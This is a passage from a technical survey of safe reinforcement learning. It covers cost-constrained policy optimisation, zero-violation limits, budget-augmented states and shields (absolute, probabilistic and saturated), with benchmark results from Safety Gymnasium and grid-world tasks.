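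Researchers usually test these algorithms on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks that grew out of a 2019 benchmark from OpenAI. In the navigation tasks, a robot must reach a goal, push a box to a target or drive in circles, and it incurs cost for touching hazards or leaving the permitted area. In the velocity tasks, it incurs cost for exceeding a speed limit. The usual cost limit is 25 per episode, which Hazra and colleagues used for three benchmark suites.

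An agent with zero cost in 95 episodes and a cost of 500 in each of 5 others has an average cost of 25 per episode, the same as an agent with a cost of exactly 25 in every episode. The inequality between violation probability and expected violations is informative only when the limit is below 1, so it does not help here.

Trained agents do keep their average cost under the limit while exceeding it in some episodes. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a plain Lagrangian agent to drive a simulated car to a series of goals. Its average cost was 19.2, under the limit of 25, but 29% of its episodes went over 25, and those averaged 48.1. This can happen even when the environment isn't random. Sootla and colleagues built a double-pendulum task in which only the starting position is random and earning more reward also means incurring more cost. CPO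 and a Lagrangian method both learned policies that favoured reward from some starting positions and low cost from others. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that even the optimal policy for the constrained MDP may break the rule on individual runs, so this is not a failure of training.

### Why not set the limit to zero?

Costs are never negative, so a policy whose expected cost is zero breaks the rule with probability zero. Setting d = 0 therefore seems to suit a hard rule, but the usual algorithms perform poorly with this limit, for reasons Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) explain in *SB-TRPO*.

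In the Lagrangian update, J_c − d can no longer be negative, so λ can rise but never fall. If an agent runs into hazards early in training, the penalty rises and stays high even after the agent has learned to avoid them. If λ starts low and rises slowly, the agent may still be unsafe when training ends, but if λ starts high, the agent may never attempt the task. The delivery robot has a 2% risk of skidding on the way round, so λ would keep rising until it reached 1,500, and the robot would then stay in the mail room permanently. Moghimi and Ávila Pires subtract a small tolerance so that λ can fall again when the agent complies.

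CPO can get stuck in another way. Suppose the robot first chooses whether to enter a corridor, and in the corridor chooses between the office door and the laboratory door. At the start of training it makes both choices at random. The best policy is always to enter the corridor and take the office door. But as long as the robot has any chance of picking the laboratory door, entering the corridor more often raises the expected cost. The trust region prevents that chance from reaching zero. CPO therefore stays in recovery, where it makes the update that cuts cost the most, and never increases the probability of entering the corridor. A robot that starts out entering the corridor half the time will deliver at most half its parcels, however long it trains.

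At each update, SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation) requires only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. It computes one step that is best for reward and one that is best for cost, then blends them. For example, suppose the cost step would lower cost by 4 and the reward step would raise cost by 2. With β = 0.75, the blend must lower cost by 3, so it consists of five-sixths cost step and one-sixth reward step. In the corridor example, the update can make the laboratory door less likely without giving up on the corridor. Wagner and colleagues prove that with β below 1, an idealised version of the update converges to the lowest achievable cost and the highest return possible at that cost, provided the numbers of states and actions are finite. For the version they ran, they prove only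 that a small enough step lowers the cost, and that it does not lower the reward unless the two goals conflict.

### Eleven algorithms with no violations allowed

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten existing algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, using the hardest level of the navigation tasks. They set the limit to zero for all ten. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps on each of five random seeds. Two measures suit a hard rule better than average cost. The *safety probability* is the share of episodes without a violation. The *safe reward* is the average return when episodes with a violation count as zero.

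The table gives both for six of the algorithms on the five navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian adjust a Lagrange multiplier. C-TRPO, which is related to CPO, reshapes the trust region to exclude unsafe policies. CUP updates the policy to increase reward, then moves it back towards the limit.

| Algorithm | Car Circle | Point Push | Car Push | Point Goal | Car Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
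| SB-TRPO | 99% / 7.5 | 79% / 0.33 | 71% / 0.38 | 68% / 1.6 | 66% / 1.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% / 7.5 | 59% / −0.29 | 65% / −0.13 | 47% / 1.3 | 45% / 1.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% / 11 | 78% / −0.49 | 89% / −0.19 | 79% / 0.09 | 75% / 0.23 |
| CPO | 99% / 0.96 | 77% / −1.2 | 93% / −1.3 | 86% / −1.3 | 82% / −0.73 |
| C-TRPO | 97% / 0.54 | 83% / −1.4 | 88% / −1.2 | 88% / −2.2 | 89% / −1.9 |
| CUP | 75% / 7.1 | 67% / 0.12 | 47% / −0.01 | 15% / 0.95 | 15% / 0.93 |

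On the four push and goal tasks, no algorithm exceeded a safety probability of about 93%, and the safest algorithm on each task earned a negative safe reward. The reward in these tasks tracks the distance to the goal, so a negative total means that the robot ended up further from the goal than it started. In videos of the trained policies, the cars that CPO and C-TRPO trained on Car Goal avoided the part of the arena with the goals and hazards. On Car Circle, they shuffled back and forth near the centre.

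SB-TRPO was the only one of the six methods with a positive safe reward on all five tasks. It complied in 98% to 100% of episodes on the velocity tasks, though CPO did just as well on one of them. But a third of its episodes on the goal tasks contained a violation. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use.

The comparison calls for some caution because most of the older algorithms were built for positive limits and ran with their default settings. Results also varied a lot between seeds. For example, TRPO-Lagrangian's 81% on Car Circle has a standard deviation of 26 points. Safe reward is also an odd measure for an agent that does badly, because an episode with a violation counts as 0, which is higher than the score for a clean episode with a return of −2.

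Wagner and colleagues also retrained four of the older algorithms with the limit raised to 15. RCPO, in the table below, is another Lagrangian method.

| Algorithm | Car Circle, limit 0 | Car Circle, limit 15 | Point Goal, limit 0 | Point Goal, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% / 11 | 44% / 6.8 | 79% / 0.09 | 82% / −0.18 |
| RCPO | 90% / 10 | 61% / 9.4 | 85% / −0.01 | 71% / 1.0 |
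| CPO | 99% / 0.96 | 54% / 8.3 | 86% / −1.3 | 69% / 0.29 |
| C-TRPO | 97% / 0.54 | 69% / 11 | 88% / −2.2 | 66% / 1.2 |

They conclude that on the easier tasks, including Car Circle, the agents became much less safe without a substantial gain in reward. This is true of the two Lagrangian methods, but CPO and C-TRPO gained a great deal of reward, because a limit of zero had kept them from learning to drive in circles at all. On Point Goal, C-TRPO with a limit of 15 came close to SB-TRPO's 68% and 1.6, so a looser limit can recover part of SB-TRPO's advantage.

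It is hard to know which limit to choose. On Swimmer Velocity, the same limit of 15 cut CPO's safety probability from 99% to 0.1%, because a swimming robot can break the speed limit a little in every episode and still keep its total cost within 15. Wagner and colleagues estimate that agents need to accumulate a cost of around 17 per episode to make progress on the hardest navigation tasks, but well below 1 on the circle and velocity tasks.

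### When an average is the right thing to limit

Researchers disagree about whether expected cost is a sensible way to state a safety rule. It fits best when costs add up across runs. A company pays for its robots' total tyre wear and electricity use, so it doesn't matter whether these are concentrated in a few trips or spread evenly over all of them. Wagner and colleagues accept limits on average cost for wear and resource use, and give the example of a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. That example supports average limits less well than it seems, because a fleet can use 80% of a charge on average while some of its robots stop halfway home.

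Their objection concerns rules against catastrophe. Nobody who runs robots near people has an acceptable number of collisions in mind, so a limit of 25 does not come from the rule. It is used because the algorithm learns better with it, so a training setting ends up in the problem statement. Sootla and colleagues similarly argue that a 99% chance of landing a plane safely may not be enough.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard rules for cases in which a single violation is catastrophic, such as colliding or exceeding voltage limits in a power grid, because enforcing them requires an accurate model and a tolerance for overcautious behaviour. It considers soft limits appropriate for exploration in simulation, for preferences and for violations the system can recover from, such as going slightly too fast. Wagner and colleagues,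 however, count speed limits in safety-critical zones among the rules a vehicle must never break, so whether a rule is hard or soft depends on where the agent operates. Sootla and colleagues concede that a guarantee for every run can be too restrictive in some applications.

The critics have the stronger argument about reporting. A designer may train with whatever limit works, but users cannot tell from average cost alone how often the agent will break a rule, and measuring the safety probability takes no extra work. The case for a zero limit in training is weaker, since most of the algorithms tested with one on the harder tasks performed much worse at the task and still broke the rule. All these figures describe behaviour under training conditions, and Kwon and colleagues' diabetes policies did worse on patients not seen in training.

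### Putting the remaining budget in the state

A policy in a constrained MDP normally does not know how much cost it has already run up in the current episode. It therefore behaves the same in a given spot whether its budget is untouched or spent. The wet-floor rule raised the same problem, and the solution is similar: add the missing memory to the state. In Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented"), the agent sees its remaining budget z, which starts at d and changes at each step by

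z ← (z − C(s, a)) / γ_c,

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With γ_c = 1, the value in the experiments, this is plain subtraction. Once z is negative, the agent receives a large penalty n at every step in place of its normal reward. Costs are never negative, so an overspent budget cannot recover and the penalty lasts until the end of the episode.

If the penalty for exceeding the budget were infinite, any policy with a nonzero chance of exceeding it would have an infinitely bad expected score. Sootla and colleagues prove that an optimal policy with a finite score therefore stays within budget with probability 1 and does the task as well as any other policy that does so. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists. In practice, computers need a finite penalty, n, so the designer must again choose a penalty weight. In the double-pendulum task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the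 number of runs over budget, but values of 10,000 or more increased it again, probably for numerical reasons.

The method works as a wrapper around the environment, so it can be combined with almost any learning algorithm. On a simple pendulum, all test runs of three such combinations stayed within budget, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO each had runs that exceeded it. On Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, a few runs still exceeded the budget. When Sootla and colleagues hid z from the double-pendulum agent but kept the penalty, the agent left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task. Sauté RL has no mechanism to prevent violations during training.

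Moghimi and Ávila Pires combine the visible budget with a different constraint, a limit on the expected *excess*, E[max(0, total cost − b)], where b is the budget. Episodes under budget therefore cannot offset episodes over it. Their simulated-car results show how much each part contributes.

| What training limits | Budget in the state | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
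| Average cost | No | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% |
| Average cost | Yes | 36.8 | 21.1 | 33% |
| Excess over budget | Yes | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Excess, with budgets varied in training | Yes | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |

With a budget of 25, showing the agent its remaining budget did not help by itself, though it could help when the budget was zero. Changing the constraint cut the share of episodes over budget from about a third to less than 1%, but also reduced return by 18%. The agent in the last row trained on randomly chosen budgets between 0 and 30. A user can give it a new budget without retraining it, but this flexibility made it somewhat less compliant.

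A budget of zero is harder to meet in some tasks than in others. In the car task above, both agents that limited the excess earned a high return at a budget of zero with almost no cost. In a more cluttered version, Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave an agent separate budgets for entering hazards, touching vases and knocking vases about. With all three budgets at zero, the agent still averaged a cost of 4.3, and its return was −0.33. With all three at 15, its cost was 12.45 and its return was 14.15.

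Recent work uses the remaining budget to decide which actions to allow. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which deals with learning from recorded data, finds the states where, for each remaining budget, some action still keeps the agent within it. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the remaining budget into a limit on each step while the agent is in use. The agent may take moderately risky actions early in an episode, and the limit tightens as it uses up its budget. The method rejects actions that exceed the limit, much as a shield does, but it depends on an accurate estimate of how much of the budget each action will use and on having an acceptable action to fall back on.

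## Blocking forbidden actions with a shield

A shield uses a model of the task to determine which actions are safe in the current situation, and the agent can carry out only those. Constrained training instead changes which actions a policy prefers, and on the harder benchmark tasks the resulting policies still broke their rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning from earlier work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to their surroundings.

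### A robot on an icy dock

To build a shield, the designer needs two automata. One is a monitor for the rule, like the one for the wet floor. The other, called the *abstraction*, is a simplified model of the environment that lists what could happen after each action but contains no probabilities or rewards. Software combines the two into a *safety game*, in which the environment repeatedly produces an observation and the agent responds with an action. The agent wins if the monitor never reports a violation. The game's *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can keep to the rule whatever the environment does.

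Suppose the delivery robot drives along an icy loading dock that ends in a drop, and its rule is never to go over the edge. The dock is divided into cells numbered by their distance from the edge, and cell 1 is the last one before the drop. A standing robot can wait or go. Going takes it one cell forward and leaves it moving. A moving robot can go on to the next cell or brake. When it brakes, it slides one or two cells, depending on the ice, and then stands still.

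The algorithm works backwards from the drop to find the losing states:

1. A robot moving in cell 1 has lost, because going on and braking both take it over the edge.
2. A robot moving in cell 2 has no safe choice either. If it goes on, it will be moving in cell 1. If it brakes, it may slide two cells and fall.
3. A robot moving in cell 3 can brake, and it will stop in cell 2 or cell 1. A standing robot can always wait. There are no more losing states to add, so the algorithm stops.

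The other states on the dock form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to stay within it.

| Cell | Standing | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait | No safe action |
| 2 | Wait | No safe action |
| 3 | Wait | Brake |
| 4 or higher | Wait or go | Go or brake |

The shield prevents a robot standing in cell 3 from setting off. The next step would only take it to cell 2, but it would then be moving and might not be able to stop in time. A filter that blocked only actions leading directly over the edge would let the robot continue to cell 1, where both actions end in a fall. Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor had this weakness in Pac-Man because it checked one move at a time.

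The game does not include the probability of each outcome, so the shield would treat braking in cell 2 as unsafe even if the robot slid two cells on only one stop in a thousand.

Alshiekh and colleagues' example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw off 0 to 1 litre per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the highest inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again. The designer does not need to know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because the agent learns this.

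### Before or after the choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. With a neural-network policy, this usually means an *action mask*, which sets the probability of each forbidden action to practically zero and scales up the rest. If four actions have a probability of 25% each and the mask removes one, the others rise to 33%. Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the usual learning update remains correct for the masked policy. The update leaves the network's score for the masked action unchanged, so the agent learns nothing directly about that action.

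A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. It can protect an already trained policy, and the policy does not have to take a list of safe actions as input. The replacement may be a fixed action, such as braking, or the agent can rank several actions and the shield uses the highest-ranked safe one.

Replacing actions makes it harder to assign credit. Suppose the robot stands in cell 3 and chooses to go, but the shield makes it wait. The robot then receives a reward of −1, which the learner could record as the result of going or of waiting. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) recommend crediting the action the robot carried out, since that action produced the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues do this too, but they also update the rejected action with either a penalty or the same reward.

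Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of assigning credit on a simulated drone, averaging over five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. Crediting the proposed action and subtracting a penalty whenever the safety check changed it gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. When the safety check replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, crediting the executed action made learning worse. One possible reason is that on-policy methods are designed to learn from actions that their current policy chose. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can use experience from other sources, so crediting the executed action should suit them better.

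Penalties for rejected actions do not always help. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only learner to find the best path ranked three actions and received no such penalties. Whether penalties help seems to depend on the algorithm and the task, so a designer has to test them.

Wherever the designer places the shield, the shield and the environment together form a new MDP, so an algorithm guaranteed to converge on any MDP will also converge on this one. This argument requires that the shield not change during learning and that, if it picks replacement actions at random, the probabilities stay fixed. The agent must also be able to see the shield's state, for the same reason it had to see the monitor's state in the wet-floor example. For a simple ban, the environment's state may already contain all the information the shield uses.

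Convergence does not show that the final policy is good, because learning would also converge under a shield that blocked everything except waiting. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for safety filters, the counterpart of shields for continuous control. If the filter blocks only actions that could make a later violation unavoidable, the best policy trained with it earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the rule. This holds only if the same filter stays on when the policy is in use. The result depends on the filter's *permissiveness*, meaning how many rule-abiding policies it leaves untouched.

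### Why the guarantee survives learning

Let W be the winning region and A(s) the set of actions that the shield allows in state s. The construction ensures two things:

- In every state s in W, A(s) contains at least one action.
- If s is in W and the agent takes an action from A(s), every possible next state is also in W.

An agent that starts in W therefore stays in W for any number of steps. The proof does not depend on the policy, so it holds for a half-trained network, a network retrained on a different task, or a policy that picks actions at random. Oh and colleagues state their version for any sequence of policies that any learning algorithm produces. The guarantee for Constrained Policy Optimization, in contrast, covered only one update at a time.

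The shield still works when the learner changes, provided the facts it relies on stay true. Most importantly, the abstraction must include everything that can happen. If the ice is smoother than the designer thought and the robot can slide three cells, braking in cell 3, which the shield allows, may send it over the edge. A cautious designer could assume a three-cell slide from the start, but the robot would then have to stop one cell earlier even on rough ice.

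A long slide far from the edge would also matter. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield only has to work in environments that match its model, so the game counts as won once the environment does something the abstraction rules out. Every action then counts as safe, so a single three-cell slide in cell 20 would switch off the protection for the rest of the run. A designer who wants the robot to stop in such a case must add that behaviour separately.

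The shield also needs accurate information about the state. If a faulty sensor places the robot in cell 4 when it is moving in cell 3, the shield will let it drive into a losing state. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system recognises the object in front of it.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the rule as written. The dock shield keeps the robot from the drop but would let it run into a person standing in cell 6.

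Oh and colleagues' experiments show that how well a filter prevents violations depends heavily on whether its safety check is valid. They trained a simulated car to reach a goal among four pillars or to drive in circles inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action and then checked whether the car could still come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations during training on either task, across five random seeds. The other filter used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with Constrained Policy Optimization or an ordinary learner whose episodes ended at each violation. With either filter, the car's final return matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

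### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five small tasks, using an ordinary desktop computer.

| Task | Rule | Time to build the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | Do not crash; do not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds | No violations, and faster learning |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Do not crash | 0.6 seconds | No violations; one version found the best path |
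| Car driving round a block | Do not hit a wall | 2 seconds | No crashes, and faster learning |
| Seaquest, a submarine video game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; otherwise do not surface without divers | Not reported | No violations, and about the same score |
| Water tank | Do not overflow or run dry; keep each valve setting for three seconds | Under 1 second | The same best policy, learned much sooner |

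Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. On the smaller grid, an unshielded learner reached the maximum reward with ordinary penalties for violations, but never with large ones. A very large penalty likewise kept the delivery robot in the mail room.

An abstraction can be very simple. In the car example, the car moved 3 pixels per step in a world 480 pixels wide, and the shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shield did not have to model the learner's neural network, which had three hidden layers.

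These tests provide little evidence about what happens when a model or a sensor is wrong. The grid shields had exact models. In Seaquest, the shield got the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator, while the learner had only the screen image. The Seaquest rules also didn't cover every danger, since they allowed the submarine to collide with enemies.

### Large state spaces and lost exploration

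The time needed to solve a safety game grows in proportion to the size of the game, but that size grows exponentially with the number of things in the game. One robot on 100 squares has 100 possible positions. With ten people who can each be on any square, there are 10²² combinations. Designers keep the game small by leaving out whatever does not affect the rule, such as the parcel's destination. Koenighofer and colleagues write that the best methods can handle billions of states but that real applications may need far more.

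Another solution is to compute the shield while the agent is running. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a two-player version of the video game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat its own apples first or make the other crash. While the snake travels down a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each possible turn at the next junction. Calculating the risk up to 17 moves ahead always took less than a second, but 20 moves took up to about 3 seconds, and the time rose exponentially from there. An earlier shield for a similar game took about six hours to compute in advance, although it covered only 10 moves and considered one opponent at a time.

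A robot with an online shield needs somewhere safe to wait if a calculation runs late. The shield can also miss dangers beyond its horizon. On the dock, a shield that looked two steps ahead would let a robot moving in cell 3 drive on, because after two more steps the robot would be in cell 1, still on the dock. The shield would need a horizon of three steps to detect the fall.

Shields are still uncommon in practice. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to a lack of convenient software and the effort of writing models. Their library, TempestPy, builds shields and connects them to Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning. It writes the models automatically for a set of small grid worlds, but the user must supply the model for any other environment.

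Blocking actions also limits the agent's exploration. In many experiments this speeds up learning, because the agent spends its time on behaviour it can use. In Koenighofer and colleagues' demonstration, a delivery drone had to avoid a second drone, which the shield's model treated as trying to hit it. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed. But a strict shield can hurt performance. In a second demonstration, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each grid cell. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone the long way round a building, and it earned less reward than with shields that allowed a little risk.

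### When someone removes the shield

An agent trained behind a shield gets little feedback that would teach it the rule. The shield replaces forbidden choices before they can cause harm, and if the learner credits those choices with the reward for the replacement action, it may rate them as highly as any others. Alshiekh and colleagues warned that the shield must stay on after training, even if the agent is penalised for rejected actions.

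Könighofer and colleagues measured the effect in Snake. They trained four agents with rewards that encouraged risky attacks on the other snake. One trained without a shield, one with an ordinary shield, and two with shields that also deducted 100 points for each blocked action. The stricter of those two shields blocked any action with more than a 1% risk of a collision, and the looser one blocked any action with more than a 50% risk. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

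| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Loose shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

When both agents played without a shield, the one trained with an ordinary shield won 172 fewer games than the one trained without a shield. Adding penalties during training recovered less than half of the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties came too early to teach the agent much, because they applied to moves that might lead to a crash several steps later, while an unshielded agent was punished when it crashed.

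The four agents did about equally well with a shield in use, so how they had trained hardly mattered in this game. But *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that agents trained with a shield outperformed agents given one only after training. The latter may have learned a strategy that the shield keeps interrupting. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) treats an agent's dependence on its filter as harmless if the filter is always on.

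Studies of action masks have found larger losses, although most of their masks blocked moves that a game's rules make impossible, not dangerous ones. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game. The agents scored 40 on maps of every size with the mask, but without it their average fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the mask cut an agent's return in the survival game Craftax from 45.6 to −0.9.

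Zabounidis and colleagues traced the collapse to the network's internal representation. In agents trained with a mask, the network's activity was almost the same whether or not a given action was valid, with a correlation of about 0.8 or more. They therefore trained the network both to play and to predict which actions were valid. This reduced the correlation to about 0.4, and an agent that used its own predictions as a mask scored 43.2. The predictions were about 99% accurate, which is enough to play well. However, replacing a shield with these predictions would remove the guarantee, since one wrong prediction could let a forbidden action through.

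*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes fading the shield out towards the end of training. The shield acts less and less often, so the agent experiences the consequences of forbidden actions and can learn to avoid them. The agent has to break the rule to learn it, so the robot on the dock would have to go over the edge. The method therefore suits rules whose violation is unfortunate but not dangerous.

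## Shields for uncertain outcomes and unknown dynamics

An absolute shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, so it would keep the delivery robot in the mail room because of the open door on its route. If every action carries some risk, the winning region is empty and the shield allows no action. A designer who can accept a small probability of violation needs a shield that judges actions by how likely they are to lead to one.

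### Small risks that add up

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes the *δ-shield*. Software first computes the risk of each action, meaning the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield compares this with the lowest risk available in the same state, and allows action a in state s if

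δ · risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk in s.

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk. The risks are stored in a lookup table, so the designer can change δ while the agent is running.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) use a short example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* to show that this rule does not limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose the robot's route has three stages and the manager accepts a 20% risk of entering the laboratory per trip. In each of the first two stages, the robot can take a shortcut with a 10% risk or a detour with no risk. The third stage has a 10% risk whatever the robot does.

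If the robot takes the first shortcut and is careful afterwards, its risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The lowest possible risk is 10%, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the shortcut. The figures are the same at the second stage, so the shield allows that shortcut too. But a robot that takes both has a risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. With ten shortcuts in a row, the total risk would be 69%, although the shield would allow each one. To keep the risk for the whole trip within 20%, the shield has to record whether the robot has already taken a shortcut.

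A fixed threshold has the same weakness. In Pranger and Könighofer's library, the shield allows every action whose risk is no higher than a threshold, or the least risky actions if none qualify. A threshold of 20% would let the robot take both shortcuts, since each has a risk of 19% when it comes up.

Threshold shields can still prevent most violations. Pranger and Könighofer tested theirs in an extended version of MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, and averaged the results over five training runs. In one test, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. An agent without a shield learned to reach the goal but fell in throughout training. In the other test, an adversary patrolled the grid. The shield's model allowed the adversary to make any move, and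 the threshold was zero, which makes the shield absolute. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary, while the unshielded agent earned little and was caught repeatedly.

### Why no shield can guarantee both safety and freedom

A designer would like a shield for a probability limit to have two properties:

- **Safety.** Whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded policy breaks the rule with probability no higher than the limit.
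- **Full permissiveness.** If a policy already meets the limit, the shield never changes its choices.

Absolute shields have both properties when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues proved that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state task in which no shield has both, no matter how much memory it uses.

Suppose a robot's probability of breaking a rule must not exceed 0.5. A lift takes it to the east floor or the west floor with equal probability. On either floor, it can cut through a laboratory, which always breaks the rule, or go round, which never does. If the robot cuts through on only one of the floors, whichever it is, it breaks the rule on half its trips and just meets the limit. If it cuts through on both, it breaks the rule on every trip.

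The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose a shield has both properties, and apply it to the policy that cuts through on both floors. This policy is over the limit, so the shield must change its choice on at least one floor.
2. If the shield changes the choice on the east floor, apply it to the policy that cuts through only there. When the robot reaches the east floor, the history and the proposed action are the same as before, so the shield makes the same change. But this policy meets the limit, so the shield is not fully permissive.
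3. If the shield changes the choice on the west floor instead, the same argument applies to the policy that cuts through only on the west floor.

To do better, the shield would need information about what the policy would have done on the floor the robot did not visit. If the limit is zero, the shield does not need this information, because cutting through on either floor already exceeds the limit.

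### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since a shield observes only one run, its designer has to decide what to assume about the others. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic* shield treats the policy as if it made the safest choices everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the policy has taken:

Σ P(reaching step k) × (risk of the choice at step k − lowest risk at step k)

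The shield allows a choice as long as this total is no more than the limit minus the lowest possible risk at the start. The *pessimistic* shield assumes the policy makes the most dangerous choices everywhere else, and allows risky choices only once the policy's choices have been safe enough to offset that assumption.

On the three-stage route, the lowest possible risk is 10% and the highest is 27.1%. With a limit of 20%, the optimistic shield therefore lets the policy add up to 10 percentage points to the lowest risk, while the pessimistic shield requires it to first cut 7.1 points from the highest. If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first shortcut, it adds 4.5 points to the lowest risk, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss. The pessimistic shield blocks it because it cuts only 4.05 points from the highest risk. Always taking the first detour cuts 8.1 points,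 so the pessimistic shield then lets the robot take the second shortcut.

The optimistic shield is fully permissive but not safe. In the lift example, it lets the robot cut through on both floors, because the extra risk on each floor is exactly 0.5. The pessimistic shield is safe, but in the same example it never lets the robot cut through.

A *saturated* shield is a safe shield that could not allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the lift example, one saturated shield allows the shortcut only on the east floor, and another allows it only on the west. A third allows it with a probability of up to 30% on the east floor and up to 70% on the west. Saturated shields exist for every MDP and every limit, but Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm for computing one directly.

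They approximate one instead. The *offline* version starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's past choices. It adds each choice to the allowed set if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The order matters because allowing an unimportant choice early in the log can use up risk that would be needed to allow a more useful one later. The *online* version starts without a log and blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, but may allow it from the next episode onwards. Updating in the middle of an episode would be unsafe. In the lift example, the shield would then accept the shortcut on whichever floor the robot reached.

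Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management task, with three agents and three limits for each. The table shows results for agents trained to pursue reward without regard to safety. The first figure is the probability of a violation and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The additive δ-shield allows an action if its risk is within a fixed amount of the lowest available risk.

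| Task and limit | No shield | Absolute | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 2% | 10.0% / 20% | 10.0% / 20% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 4.7% / 84% | 5.0% / 85% |
| Small drone grid, 20% | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 54% | 20.0% / 66% |
| Large drone grid, 20% | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% | 20.0% / 74% |

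In the corridor, the absolute shield blocked 98% of the agent's choices. The ordinary δ-shield did no better on any task, because it sets its threshold as a multiple of the lowest achievable risk, which was zero in every task. The additive version tended to behave either like an absolute shield or like no shield, and it exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit. On the large drone grid it stayed within the limit and allowed more choices than the new shields, but nothing guaranteed that result.

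The new shields need a lot of data because each entry covers one exact history. When an agent acted at random on the small drone grid, the offline shield allowed 72% of choices, no more than the absolute shield. A version that uses only the current state allowed 81% at the 20% limit, though in the corridor it was often much stricter than the offline shield. Even the slowest shield handled about 700 choices per second, so computing time was not a problem.

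### Guarding against every plausible model

All these calculations need correct transition probabilities. If the robot has a 2% risk of skidding each time it passes the open door, it has a 13% chance of making 100 passes without a skid. After such a run, the obvious estimate of the risk is zero, and a shield built on that estimate would treat the door as harmless.

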